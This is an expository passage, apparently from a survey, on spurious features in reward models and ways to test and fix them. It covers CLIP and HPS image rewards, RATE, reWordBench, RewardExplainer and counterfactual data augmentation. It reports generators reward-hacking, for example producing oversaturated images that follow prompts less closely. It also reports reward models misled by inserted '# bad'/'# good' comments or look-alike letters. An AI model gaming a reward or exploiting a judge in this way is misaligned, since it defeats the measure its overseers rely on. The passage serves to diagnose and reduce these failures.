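| Answer | Cosine with the goal vector | Cosine with the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good, plain (0.9, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
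| Poor, styled (0.1, 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The same embedding could thus produce a sound reward head and a misleading goal vector. Subtracting the average embedding of the rejected responses from the goal vector would fix this example, but it would not help if style separated preferred from rejected responses more than quality did.

Some evidence suggests that traits of the goal examples carry over into generated text. Nath and colleagues built the goal vector by averaging over 20 responses that annotators had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, then used similarity to it to choose among possible continuations. GPT-4 compared the results with those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The widest margin was in complexity, where GPT-4 favored the text chosen with the goal vector 60.8 percent of the time. Complexity was one of the aims, but the average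 would also have contained anything else the 20 responses had in common.

The planted-prefix experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Such a prefix is the kind of trait that should lower L_C, yet Nath and colleagues' design lost somewhat less accuracy than the standard reward model. The experiment did not measure similarity to the goal vector, where the argument above predicts the most trouble. However, Nath and colleagues found that this similarity correlates with the reward on unfinished responses, as expected when both come from the same embedding.

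### CLIP similarity as a reward for control

A CLIP reward takes its goal vector from a sentence. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling." CLIP's text encoder turns the description into the goal vector g, and at each step its image encoder turns a rendered picture of the robot into a vector s. Both vectors have length one, and the reward is their dot product, s · g.

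The picture also shows things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues use a second sentence that describes the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot," and embed it as b. Goal-baseline regularization then computes

R(s) = 1 − ½ · ‖ α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g. With α = 0 this is the original reward. With α = 1, only movement along the line from baseline to goal counts.

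In an example with three axes (kneeling, robot and background), b is (0, 1, 0) and the goal g is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A kneeling robot in front of a distracting background, at (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and a standing robot with no background, at (0, 1, 0), both have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. Setting α = 1 raises the kneeling robot's reward to 0.998 and leaves the standing robot's at 0.8.

The projection works here because neither sentence's embedding has a background component. If most of the kneeling people in CLIP's training images were in churches, the embedding of "kneeling" might point partly toward church interiors, and projecting onto the line from b to g would keep that part. The method removes features that the goal sentence doesn't add to the baseline, and these aren't always the features that are irrelevant to the task.

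With the unregularized reward, the robot learned five of eight poses with a 100 percent success rate, including kneeling, sitting in the lotus position and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the recordings and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. For kneeling, regularization brought the reward closer to human labels, as measured by EPIC distance.

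Rendering made a large difference. With the simulator's original colors and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic colors raised this to 91 percent, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100 percent. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a hilltop, training failed with the default graphics and succeeded when the mountain was drawn more realistically. The reward for the same behavior therefore depended on irrelevant visual features. The robot couldn't exploit this because it couldn't change the rendering, but a policy that can change lighting or viewpoint might.

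Model size also mattered. The kneeling task succeeded only with the largest of four CLIP models and failed completely with the other three, although EPIC distance improved smoothly with size.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, describe a reward of this type that misled the policy. In a door-opening task, a simulated arm moved its gripper to where it would be once the door was open, without touching the handle, and got stuck there. In a window task, the arm stopped beside the window, also without touching the handle. Fu and colleagues attribute such errors to the gap between CLIP's training images and the simulator. The door case also looks like a shortcut, since the gripper's final position correlates with success but doesn't open the door.

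Their remedy leaves CLIP frozen and adds a small trainable network to each encoder. A ranking loss trains these networks to score images from successful attempts higher, by a margin, than images from failed ones. A failed attempt with the gripper in its final position but the door still shut is very useful because it breaks the correlation, like the disagreeing pairs in the two-weight example. Another part of the loss ranks later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones, and by itself would favor the gripper's final position. The method also needs successful attempts to learn from, so a second agent, trained only on the task's own success signal, takes turns with the first controlling the arm until they have collected some.

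Computing the reward differently may offer some protection. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) compare each image with many possible goals and convert the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the probability of the requested goal passes a threshold, and the attempt ends. If stronger lighting raised the similarity to every goal by the same amount, the softmax would cancel the increase. Once the probability passes the threshold, exaggerating a feature further adds no reward.

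In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, the true reward rose together with the CLIP reward. Within their training budget, Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, meaning that the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. However, the agent's CLIP reward consistently differed from its true reward, so the threshold did not remove the errors.

### Preference models built on CLIP

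CLIP similarity measures how well a picture fits a text, which is only part of what people want from an image generator. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images. According to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025), PickScore was trained on users' choices from a collection called Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 on 798,000 choices on 433,760 image pairs. PickScore still compares the embeddings of the prompt and the image, and training fits these scores to the recorded choices. When one of two images is the clear winner, this amounts to using the Bradley-Terry loss with similarity to the prompt as the reward. Both images have the same prompt, so the model can lower the loss only by using differences between the images, including brightness and color.

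In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied nine reward models on inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one. GPT-4 rated the trained generator's outputs for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of color.

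| Generator | Reward model that chose the pairs | Brightness | Composition | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Training with HPSv2 led to brighter, busier and more colorful pictures than training with PickScore for both generators, although the gaps were around one point or less with FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 favors such pictures and PickScore favors the opposite. But without ratings for the untrained generators, one can conclude only that the two reward models differ.

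To find the source, they had GPT-4 rate 1,000 preference pairs from each training set. In HPSv2's data, the preferred image scored 1.4 points higher for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for color. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were all under 0.3. The ratings plausibly explain HPSv2's tendency, but they explain PickScore's less well, since differences near zero should produce a neutral model rather than one that favors dim pictures. The ratings also don't settle whether vivid color is spurious, because if the annotators liked it for its own sake, HPSv2 learned their taste correctly.

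Whether the tendency did any harm depended on the generator. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, and on one benchmark GPT-4 gave the version trained with PickScore's pairs 82.7 out of 100 for overall quality, compared with 79.9 for the version trained with HPSv2's pairs. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and its HPSv2 version scored slightly higher than its PickScore version, 84.7 to 84.2. Yuan and colleagues also averaged the rankings of all nine reward models. For both generators, this gave brightness, composition and color between those of PickScore and HPSv2.

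GPT-4's ratings describe generated pictures, so they are indirect evidence about the reward models. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) took 210 photographs of faces, lightened or darkened the skin in small steps, left the rest of each picture unchanged, and rescored the images with PickScore. The average score was highest for the unedited photographs and fell by similar amounts whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Shifting the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by about as much. In this narrow test, PickScore showed no measurable preference for darker images and mainly penalized departures from the original.

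HPSv2 behaved less consistently. When it chose the best of four photographs, the skin in its choices was 4.3 degrees lighter on a standard dermatological scale than in randomly chosen ones. When it chose among computer-generated faces, the skin was 14.3 degrees darker. An audit based only on generated faces would have reported the wrong direction for photographs. Xu thinks the generated faces give misleading results because their rendering varies with skin tone.

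Optimization can also change the apparent race of the person in an image. Xu cites an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues in which optimizing images for HPS or ImageReward changed the classification of more than 80 percent of Black subjects to White. The change also involves hair and facial features, so a shift in skin lightness alone can't reproduce it. ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model, so the problem is not limited to CLIP.

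### Reinforcement learning against image rewards

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, the reward model only sorted finished images into pairs. Reinforcement learning tests a reward model more severely, because the generator keeps producing new images and is trained to raise their scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B against several rewards. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score for about 1,200 steps, then the metrics began to collapse. The images took on striking, oversaturated colors and matched the prompt less closely. Two rewards for matching the prompt, one based on an object detector and the other on a multimodal language model, led instead to simple scenes centered on the requested objects.

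The generator produced visible defects under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies that merged with other objects. To check whether the reward models could detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a defective one for the same prompt. A reward model was correct if it scored the clean image higher, and a tie counted as half correct.

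| Reward model | Basis | Clean image ranked higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 53 |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | 42 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | Multimodal language model | 65 |
| Object detector | Grounding DINO | 58 |
| Prompt-matching reward | Multimodal language model | 56 |

The two CLIP-based models did about as well as guessing or worse. Contrastive training may explain this, since matching a caption to a photograph rarely requires counting fingers. But the reward models also differ in size and training data, and the others were far from reliable. When Hong and colleagues added a reward designed to detect artifacts, the HPS-trained generator's realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Before reward training, the generator had scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics, so training on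 HPS alone had raised both scores despite the saturated colors.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern with HPSv2 as the reward model. The score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style instead.

The training algorithm may be part of the problem. GRPO, a common method, generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four images scoring 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 would end up with values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the gaps between their scores were a hundred times larger. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), CLIP and HPS-v2.1 give nearly identical scores to images for the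 same prompt, so the generator mostly optimizes for tiny, spurious differences.

This explanation complements the one based on biased reward models. If the tiny score differences were pure noise, they would not push the generator in any consistent direction, so steady movement toward saturated color requires a consistent bias in the scores. The bias can be slight, because normalization gives a slight bias as much influence as a strong one when the images are otherwise nearly tied. *Pref-GRPO* avoids the compressed scores by comparing images in pairs, and reports that the images did not degrade in the same way over long training.

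### Color jitter

A direct remedy for a color shortcut is color jitter, which randomly alters the colors of training images so that color becomes an unreliable cue. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used it to train a reward model on about five million votes from a public website where users compare image generators. They randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of every training image by up to 5 percent and its hue by up to 2.5 percent, then added faint noise. Their model is built on Qwen, a multimodal language model, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the experiment doesn't test jitter on a CLIP model. They also didn't train a version without jitter for comparison.

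Changes this small can remove only part of a brightness shortcut. If the preferred image is 3 percent brighter and each image gets its own random factor, the preferred image will still be brighter about three quarters of the time. If it is 10 percent brighter, jitter will almost never reverse the order. Stronger jitter would weaken the shortcut further, but it would also hide information the reward model needs when a prompt asks for a dark scene or muted colors. Jitter also does not address complex composition, the other tendency Yuan and colleagues found in HPSv2.

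The jittered reward model could still be exploited. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues optimized the generator FLUX.2 against it alone, the best version won only 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained generator, judged by a Gemini model, and its images followed the prompt less and less closely. Even after they added rewards for following the prompt, a review of 205 failures found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style. Oversaturated color was not a recurring fault, which is consistent with jitter having helped, but a different dataset or encoder could also explain this.

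They then wrote a detector for each fault. Giving the generator extra reward for passing the detectors produced a win rate of only 53 percent. Canceling any above-average preference reward when a detector found a fault raised this to 63 percent, but the version with no detectors had reached 64. The detectors could only target faults that people had already noticed.

### HPSv3 and the role of contrastive training

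HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a Qwen vision-language model, again trained on more than a million human comparisons. If contrastive encoders were the main cause of reward hacking in image generation, HPSv3 should suffer much less from it.

HPSv3 does not appear to reliably reward images for following the prompt. In one example from Lim and Gandelsman (2026), *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, the prompt asks for a black-and-white film look, but HPSv3 scored a color image at 10.95 and a black-and-white one at 9.28. They also trained a language model to rewrite prompts for a frozen image generator, using HPSv3 as the reward. With FLUX.1, the resulting images beat the default ones 67.5 percent of the time when scored by HPSv3, but only 12.5 percent when judged by Gemini, which they had instructed to consider both the prompt and the picture's appeal. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the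 figures were 65.4 and 37.7 percent.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more finely by breaking each prompt into yes-or-no questions about the image. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33 percent and lowered the share of questions answered "yes" by about 14 percent. Training FLUX.1 on PickScore alone lowered that share by only 1.1 percent. These results don't support the idea that CLIP models are worse, but they don't show that PickScore is safer either, because the generators differed.

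Ban, Hsu and colleagues made a closer comparison by optimizing the same generator separately against PickScore and their own Qwen-based model. Both runs made the generator less faithful to the prompt. The two judges ranked the runs differently on overall quality. With Gemini as judge, the win rate against the untrained generator was 51 percent for the Qwen-based run and 46 percent for the PickScore run. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rates were 42 and 52 percent, respectively.

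Contrastive training is therefore not necessary for these failures. HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP and differ mainly in the preference data they were trained on, so their opposite tendencies suggest that the data matter more than the encoder for color and brightness. CLIP may still contribute in a less visible way. If its embedding barely encodes whether a hand has five fingers, a reward head or a fine-tuned similarity score has to rank images by other features that are easier to read from the embedding, such as color.

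The comparison with HPSv3 is limited because replacing CLIP with Qwen may not entirely remove the influence of contrastive training. Multimodal language models often take their image encoder from a model trained that way. A cleaner experiment would train two reward models on the same choices, with image encoders that differ only in whether their pretraining was contrastive, and then compare how their scores change when the same images are recolored.

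## Testing reward models with rewritten responses

Recoloring an image and measuring the change in its reward directly tests whether the reward relies on color. The same test works for any property that an experimenter can change while holding everything else fixed. Xu tested skin lightness this way. Text is harder to edit cleanly because the words added to lengthen an answer also add meaning.

Comparing the average reward of the long and short responses already in a dataset, without editing them, can give a misleading measure of length bias because the two groups may also differ in quality. Suppose a linear head has weights of 2 on quality and 0 on length. If the long responses average 0.8 in quality and the short ones 0.3, the long ones will score 1 point higher on average, even though the model has no length bias. The comparison can also miss a real bias. If the weights are 2 and 1, and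 the long responses average 1 higher on the length feature but 0.5 lower in quality, the two groups get the same average reward. More data of the same kind would make these averages more precise but wouldn't remove the effect of the quality difference.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method. What they want to know is the average treatment effect of an attribute:

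ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

X is a prompt, R is the reward, Y(1) is a response with the attribute, and Y(0) is an otherwise identical response without it. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the other has to be written.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o often makes other changes, such as correcting typos or tidying the format. In one example, the reward model gave −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores without accounting for the typo fixes would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

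The remedy is to rewrite the response a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of starting with a vowel, which is zero.

If Re(y, w) is the rewrite of response y that gives the attribute the value w, the estimate for a response that starts with the attribute is

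δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that starts without it,

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of δ over the dataset estimates the ATE. The averages for responses that originally had the attribute and for those that didn't can differ, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward more than the reverse change raises it.

To see why the errors cancel, suppose the reward is a sum A(w, z) + B(ξ). Here z stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ for everything it may alter by accident. If the first rewrite has accidental features ξ₁ and the second has ξ₂, then for a response that starts with the attribute

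δ = A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)

If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the two B terms are equal on average and drop out.

The cancellation fails when the accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o probably fixes typos whether it is adding a vowel or removing one. Changes that accompany length may not cancel, because GPT-4o may lengthen an answer by adding explanations and shorten it by cutting them. For a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the original response 0.134, the lengthened version 0.174 and the version shortened again 0.163. Comparing the lengthened version with the original gives an estimated length effect of about 0.04, while comparing it with the version shortened again gives about 0.01. Most of the apparent effect came from changes that survived both rewrites. But the remaining 0.01 still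 includes the value of any explanation that GPT-4o added when lengthening the response and removed when shortening it.

The reward must also be a sum of this form. If a reward model penalized messy formatting only in long answers, comparing two tidy versions would give the wrong effect of length for the messy originals. Reber and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for the method to be unbiased, but don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

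Some attributes also don't suit some texts. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced the phrase "frustratingly square." In other cases, it answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, until the instructions told it not to.

### RATE against the naive comparison

To test RATE where the right answer is known, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

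In another test, a classifier that scores how positive a text is served as the reward model, so length should hardly matter. The researchers resampled film reviews to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and RATE's did not change. At the extreme, the effects of length and sentiment could not be separated using the original reviews alone, as in the two-weight example. Rewriting solves this by creating the missing combinations, short positive reviews and long negative ones.

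On three open reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One of the three models came from an attempt to remove length bias and other biases from another. According to RATE, its length bias fell less than the naive comparison implies, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

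If GPT-4o adds useful content while lengthening an answer, that content would inflate RATE's estimate of the effect of length. A low estimate is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong average preference for length. Opposite effects on different kinds of prompt could still cancel in the average, as they could under the penalty on score distributions.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

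RATE measures the size of one attribute's effect. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested many more edits, but checked only whether reward models still ranked the better response higher. It took preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and applied 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. It compared rankings rather than raw scores because few edits are perfectly neutral. For instance, putting quotation marks around an answer makes its style slightly worse, but if both answers get them, the better one should still rank higher.

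The tests covered seven reward models that output a score and three language models that pick the better of two responses. The table shows accuracy before and after five of the transformations. The first two models in the table output scores, and Skywork-Critic picks a response.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B (%) | InternLM2 20B (%) | Skywork-Critic 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
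| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Swap the two answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Add "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The clearest example of a spurious feature is the answer format in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, rewards fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones. Skywork-Reward 8B's 95 percent accuracy evidently depended partly on the box. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall, so a model can score high on these pairs without relying on the format.

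Adding "# bad" to both programs hardly affected these three models, so the extra text alone can't explain why their accuracy collapsed when the labels differed. With different labels, two of the three did worse than guessing, so they usually followed the labels rather than the code.

The other losses are harder to interpret. Swapping in look-alike letters is invisible to a person but breaks the text into unfamiliar tokens, so the drop in accuracy shows that the models are brittle but doesn't identify a particular feature they favor. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with only small manual checks, and may have blurred some real differences between the responses. One reward model improved on some edits, with its accuracy rising from 71 to 83 percent when the researchers appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true."

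The transformations also change the ranking of reward models. The score-based model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. On RewardBench's harder conversations, this cut the average drop in accuracy on transformed pairs from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6 to 66.4 percent, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 54.1 to 57.7 percent. The training used only paraphrases, yet the model also became more robust to other edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the paper on Crome, trains reward models on counterfactual pairs and tests them on reWordBench.

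### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An experimenter who chooses which edits to test can miss the ones that matter, but if responses are very short, the experimenter can test every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, as the later comparison of Llama and Gemma did. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

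The highest-scoring words in each list were mostly unsurprising, such as "love" and "freedom." But in a three-billion-parameter Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "jihadists" and most fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety training data, where they accompany hateful text. If so, the reward model learned to penalize the words themselves as well as the hateful text.

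They also found that common words tended to score higher. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for each word's sentiment. Frequency still had a significant positive effect in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, two for the "best thing" prompt and eight for the "worst thing" prompt. How often a word occurs shouldn't make it a better answer to any of these prompts. But this result comes from a regression over existing words, so it has the same weakness as the naive method, because common words may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency and sentiment.

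Most tokens scored poorly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible," scored well on both, so these two rankings were not mirror images either.

Developers train reward models on full responses, which are very different from one-word answers, so a very low score for a word on its own doesn't show that the word would lower the score of a good paragraph. Testing that would require changing only that word in a full answer, such as replacing "homosexuals" with the name of another group.

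### Removing the image

Some reward models score answers to questions about a picture. An experimenter can test such a model by removing the picture. If the model ranks the answers just as well without it, the model can't be checking them against the picture.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of this kind, using an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model with a linear reward head. They also trained text-only versions on the same pairs with the images removed. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset.

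| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model trained with images scored only 2.8 points lower on average when the images were removed from the test, so the text alone was nearly enough to identify the preferred answer.

The rules that worked on one dataset often failed on another. Accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent, averaged over the six ways of training on one dataset and testing on a different one. The model trained on POVID scored 100 percent on its own dataset but 47.8 percent on one of the others.

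To connect this drop to the text, Li and colleagues used the text-only model to split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it ranked correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The model that saw the images was 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with a range from 14.2 to 57.5 across the six cases. Some gap is expected because two models trained on the same pairs will share some mistakes and some pairs are hard for any model. But a model that mainly compared the answers with the image should not do so much worse on those pairs.

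Length explains only part of the shortcut. The preferred answer was longer in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's training pairs and 31.5 percent of POVID's, but the text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced length in the test pairs. POVID's creators made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, which often added description that the question didn't call for. This seems to be a more specific cause of the shortcut in POVID, because a reward model can learn to penalize the extra description whether or not it is true.

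Li and colleagues also used the text-only model during training. They multiplied each pair's loss by

L_text / (L + L_text)

where L is the loss of the model with images and L_text is the loss of the text-only model. If L is 0.5, a pair that the text-only model gets badly wrong, with a loss of 2, has a weight of 0.8, while an easy pair with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.17. Accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, and accuracy within datasets fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. The method needs no name for the shortcut, only the knowledge that it lies in the text. It could also reduce the weight of legitimate textual evidence, since some wrong answers are recognizable without a picture.

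### Finding biases that nobody has named

A reward model could pass tests for length, format and typos and still favor answers that repeat the question. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a language model to propose what to test in *RewardExplainer*. Given a prompt and two responses, the language model writes short hypotheses about why the reward model scored one higher, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

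Another language model then tests each hypothesis by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The hypothesis passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. He and colleagues trained the explainer further with DPO, using hypotheses that passed as preferred examples and others as rejected ones.

Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against the error that RATE corrects. A rewriter that always tidied the text would help a hypothesis pass the first test but make it fail the second. The protection is incomplete because each edit can have its own side effects. In one published example, the hypothesis is that the reward model favors a direct answer before any context. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the original response contains the confusing claim that cattle "have wings or the ability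 to fly" but can't fly naturally. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This made the answer more direct, but it also added a clear, correct statement that the original lacked.

He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new response pairs, with three hypotheses for each. For one reward model, FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the explainer's hypotheses passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's and 21.1 percent for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The tests consider only the direction of each change in reward, so about 25 percent would pass if the changes were random. The explainer does clearly better than that, but about half of its hypotheses still fail.

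To look for biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a hypothesis only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining hypotheses into six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording that makes an answer seem more expert
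- restating details from the user's prompt
- mentioning related uses or topics that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording than the content justifies
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem more credible

The list goes beyond well-known biases. Its last two items would be hard to find with a single test for "confidence" because they push in nearly opposite directions. But the filter can't find a bias that annotators share, because the reward model's scores would then match their judgments. With only 50 pairs, it will also miss most rare behaviors.

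He and colleagues had two language models rate the edits for 50 response pairs. The edits scored above 9 out of 10 on average for making the intended change and little else, although one of the judges was the same model that had written them. The researchers also trained the explainer three times with different random seeds, and its pass rates on RM-Mistral-7B ranged from 42.9 to 44.5 percent. In each run, it outperformed GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin, which averaged about six points.

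They also tried to remove the biases. They inserted the six behaviors into rejected responses, mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs, and continued training RM-Mistral-7B on the mixture. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a set of pairs designed to expose exploitable reward models.

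| Further training | Overall (%) | Surface features (%) | Style (%) | Faulty reasoning (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Off-topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 81.3 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 72.4 | 69.5 |
| Half with inserted biases | 78.7 | 83.3 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 74.3 |

Ordinary data accounts for 6 of the 8.5 points gained, and the targeted pairs added the other 2.5. Most of the six behaviors concern surface and style, but the control model did slightly better in those two categories. The added gain is therefore weak evidence that these six behaviors had misled the reward model. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, accuracy fell from 63.5 to 62.2 percent with the targeted pairs and to 61.6 percent with the ordinary pairs.

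### What the change in score leaves open

Even a perfect edit produces only one number, the change in the reward. For a linear head, that number is w · δ, where δ is now the shift in the embedding. Suppose lengthening an answer moves its embedding by 0.2 along a direction for detail and by 0.5 along a direction for length. A head with weights (2.5, 0) on these directions raises the score by 0.5 because it responds to the detail that came with the extra words. A head with weights (0, 1) raises it by the same amount because it responds to length itself. A head with weights (2.5, −1) wouldn't change the score at all, although it uses both directions. Telling these heads apart requires either further edits that separate length from detail or a way to inspect the embedding directly.

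## Training on counterfactual responses

Developers can use edited responses to train a reward model as well as to test one. If longer answers usually win in the preference data, developers can add pairs in which the longer answer loses, or pairs of equally good answers of different lengths, labeled as ties. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, breaks the correlation between a property and the preference label by adding examples that don't follow it.

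In the two-weight example, pairs in which the better answer was shorter could separate the effect of quality from that of length. Adding pairs that differ only in quality would also separate them, giving weights of (2, 0), as would adding ties between answers that differ only in length.

### Edited film reviews

The method comes from text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative ones into positive ones, without unnecessary changes. Before the edits, a simple word-based classifier treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. A worker might make a negative review of a horror film positive by raising the rating from 3 stars to 8 and replacing "worst" with a kinder word.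 The film is still a horror film, so "horror" now appears with both labels and no longer predicts either.

| Training reviews | Word-based, original reviews (%) | Word-based, edited reviews (%) | BERT, original reviews (%) | BERT, edited reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

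Doubling the original training data barely improved the word-based classifier's accuracy on edited reviews, but adding edited reviews raised it by 36 points. Some of that gain may come from learning the workers' editing style, since BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones 77.3 percent of the time. Tests on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts avoid this problem. On these, BERT trained on both original and edited reviews was 3.6 to 5.1 points more accurate than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews.

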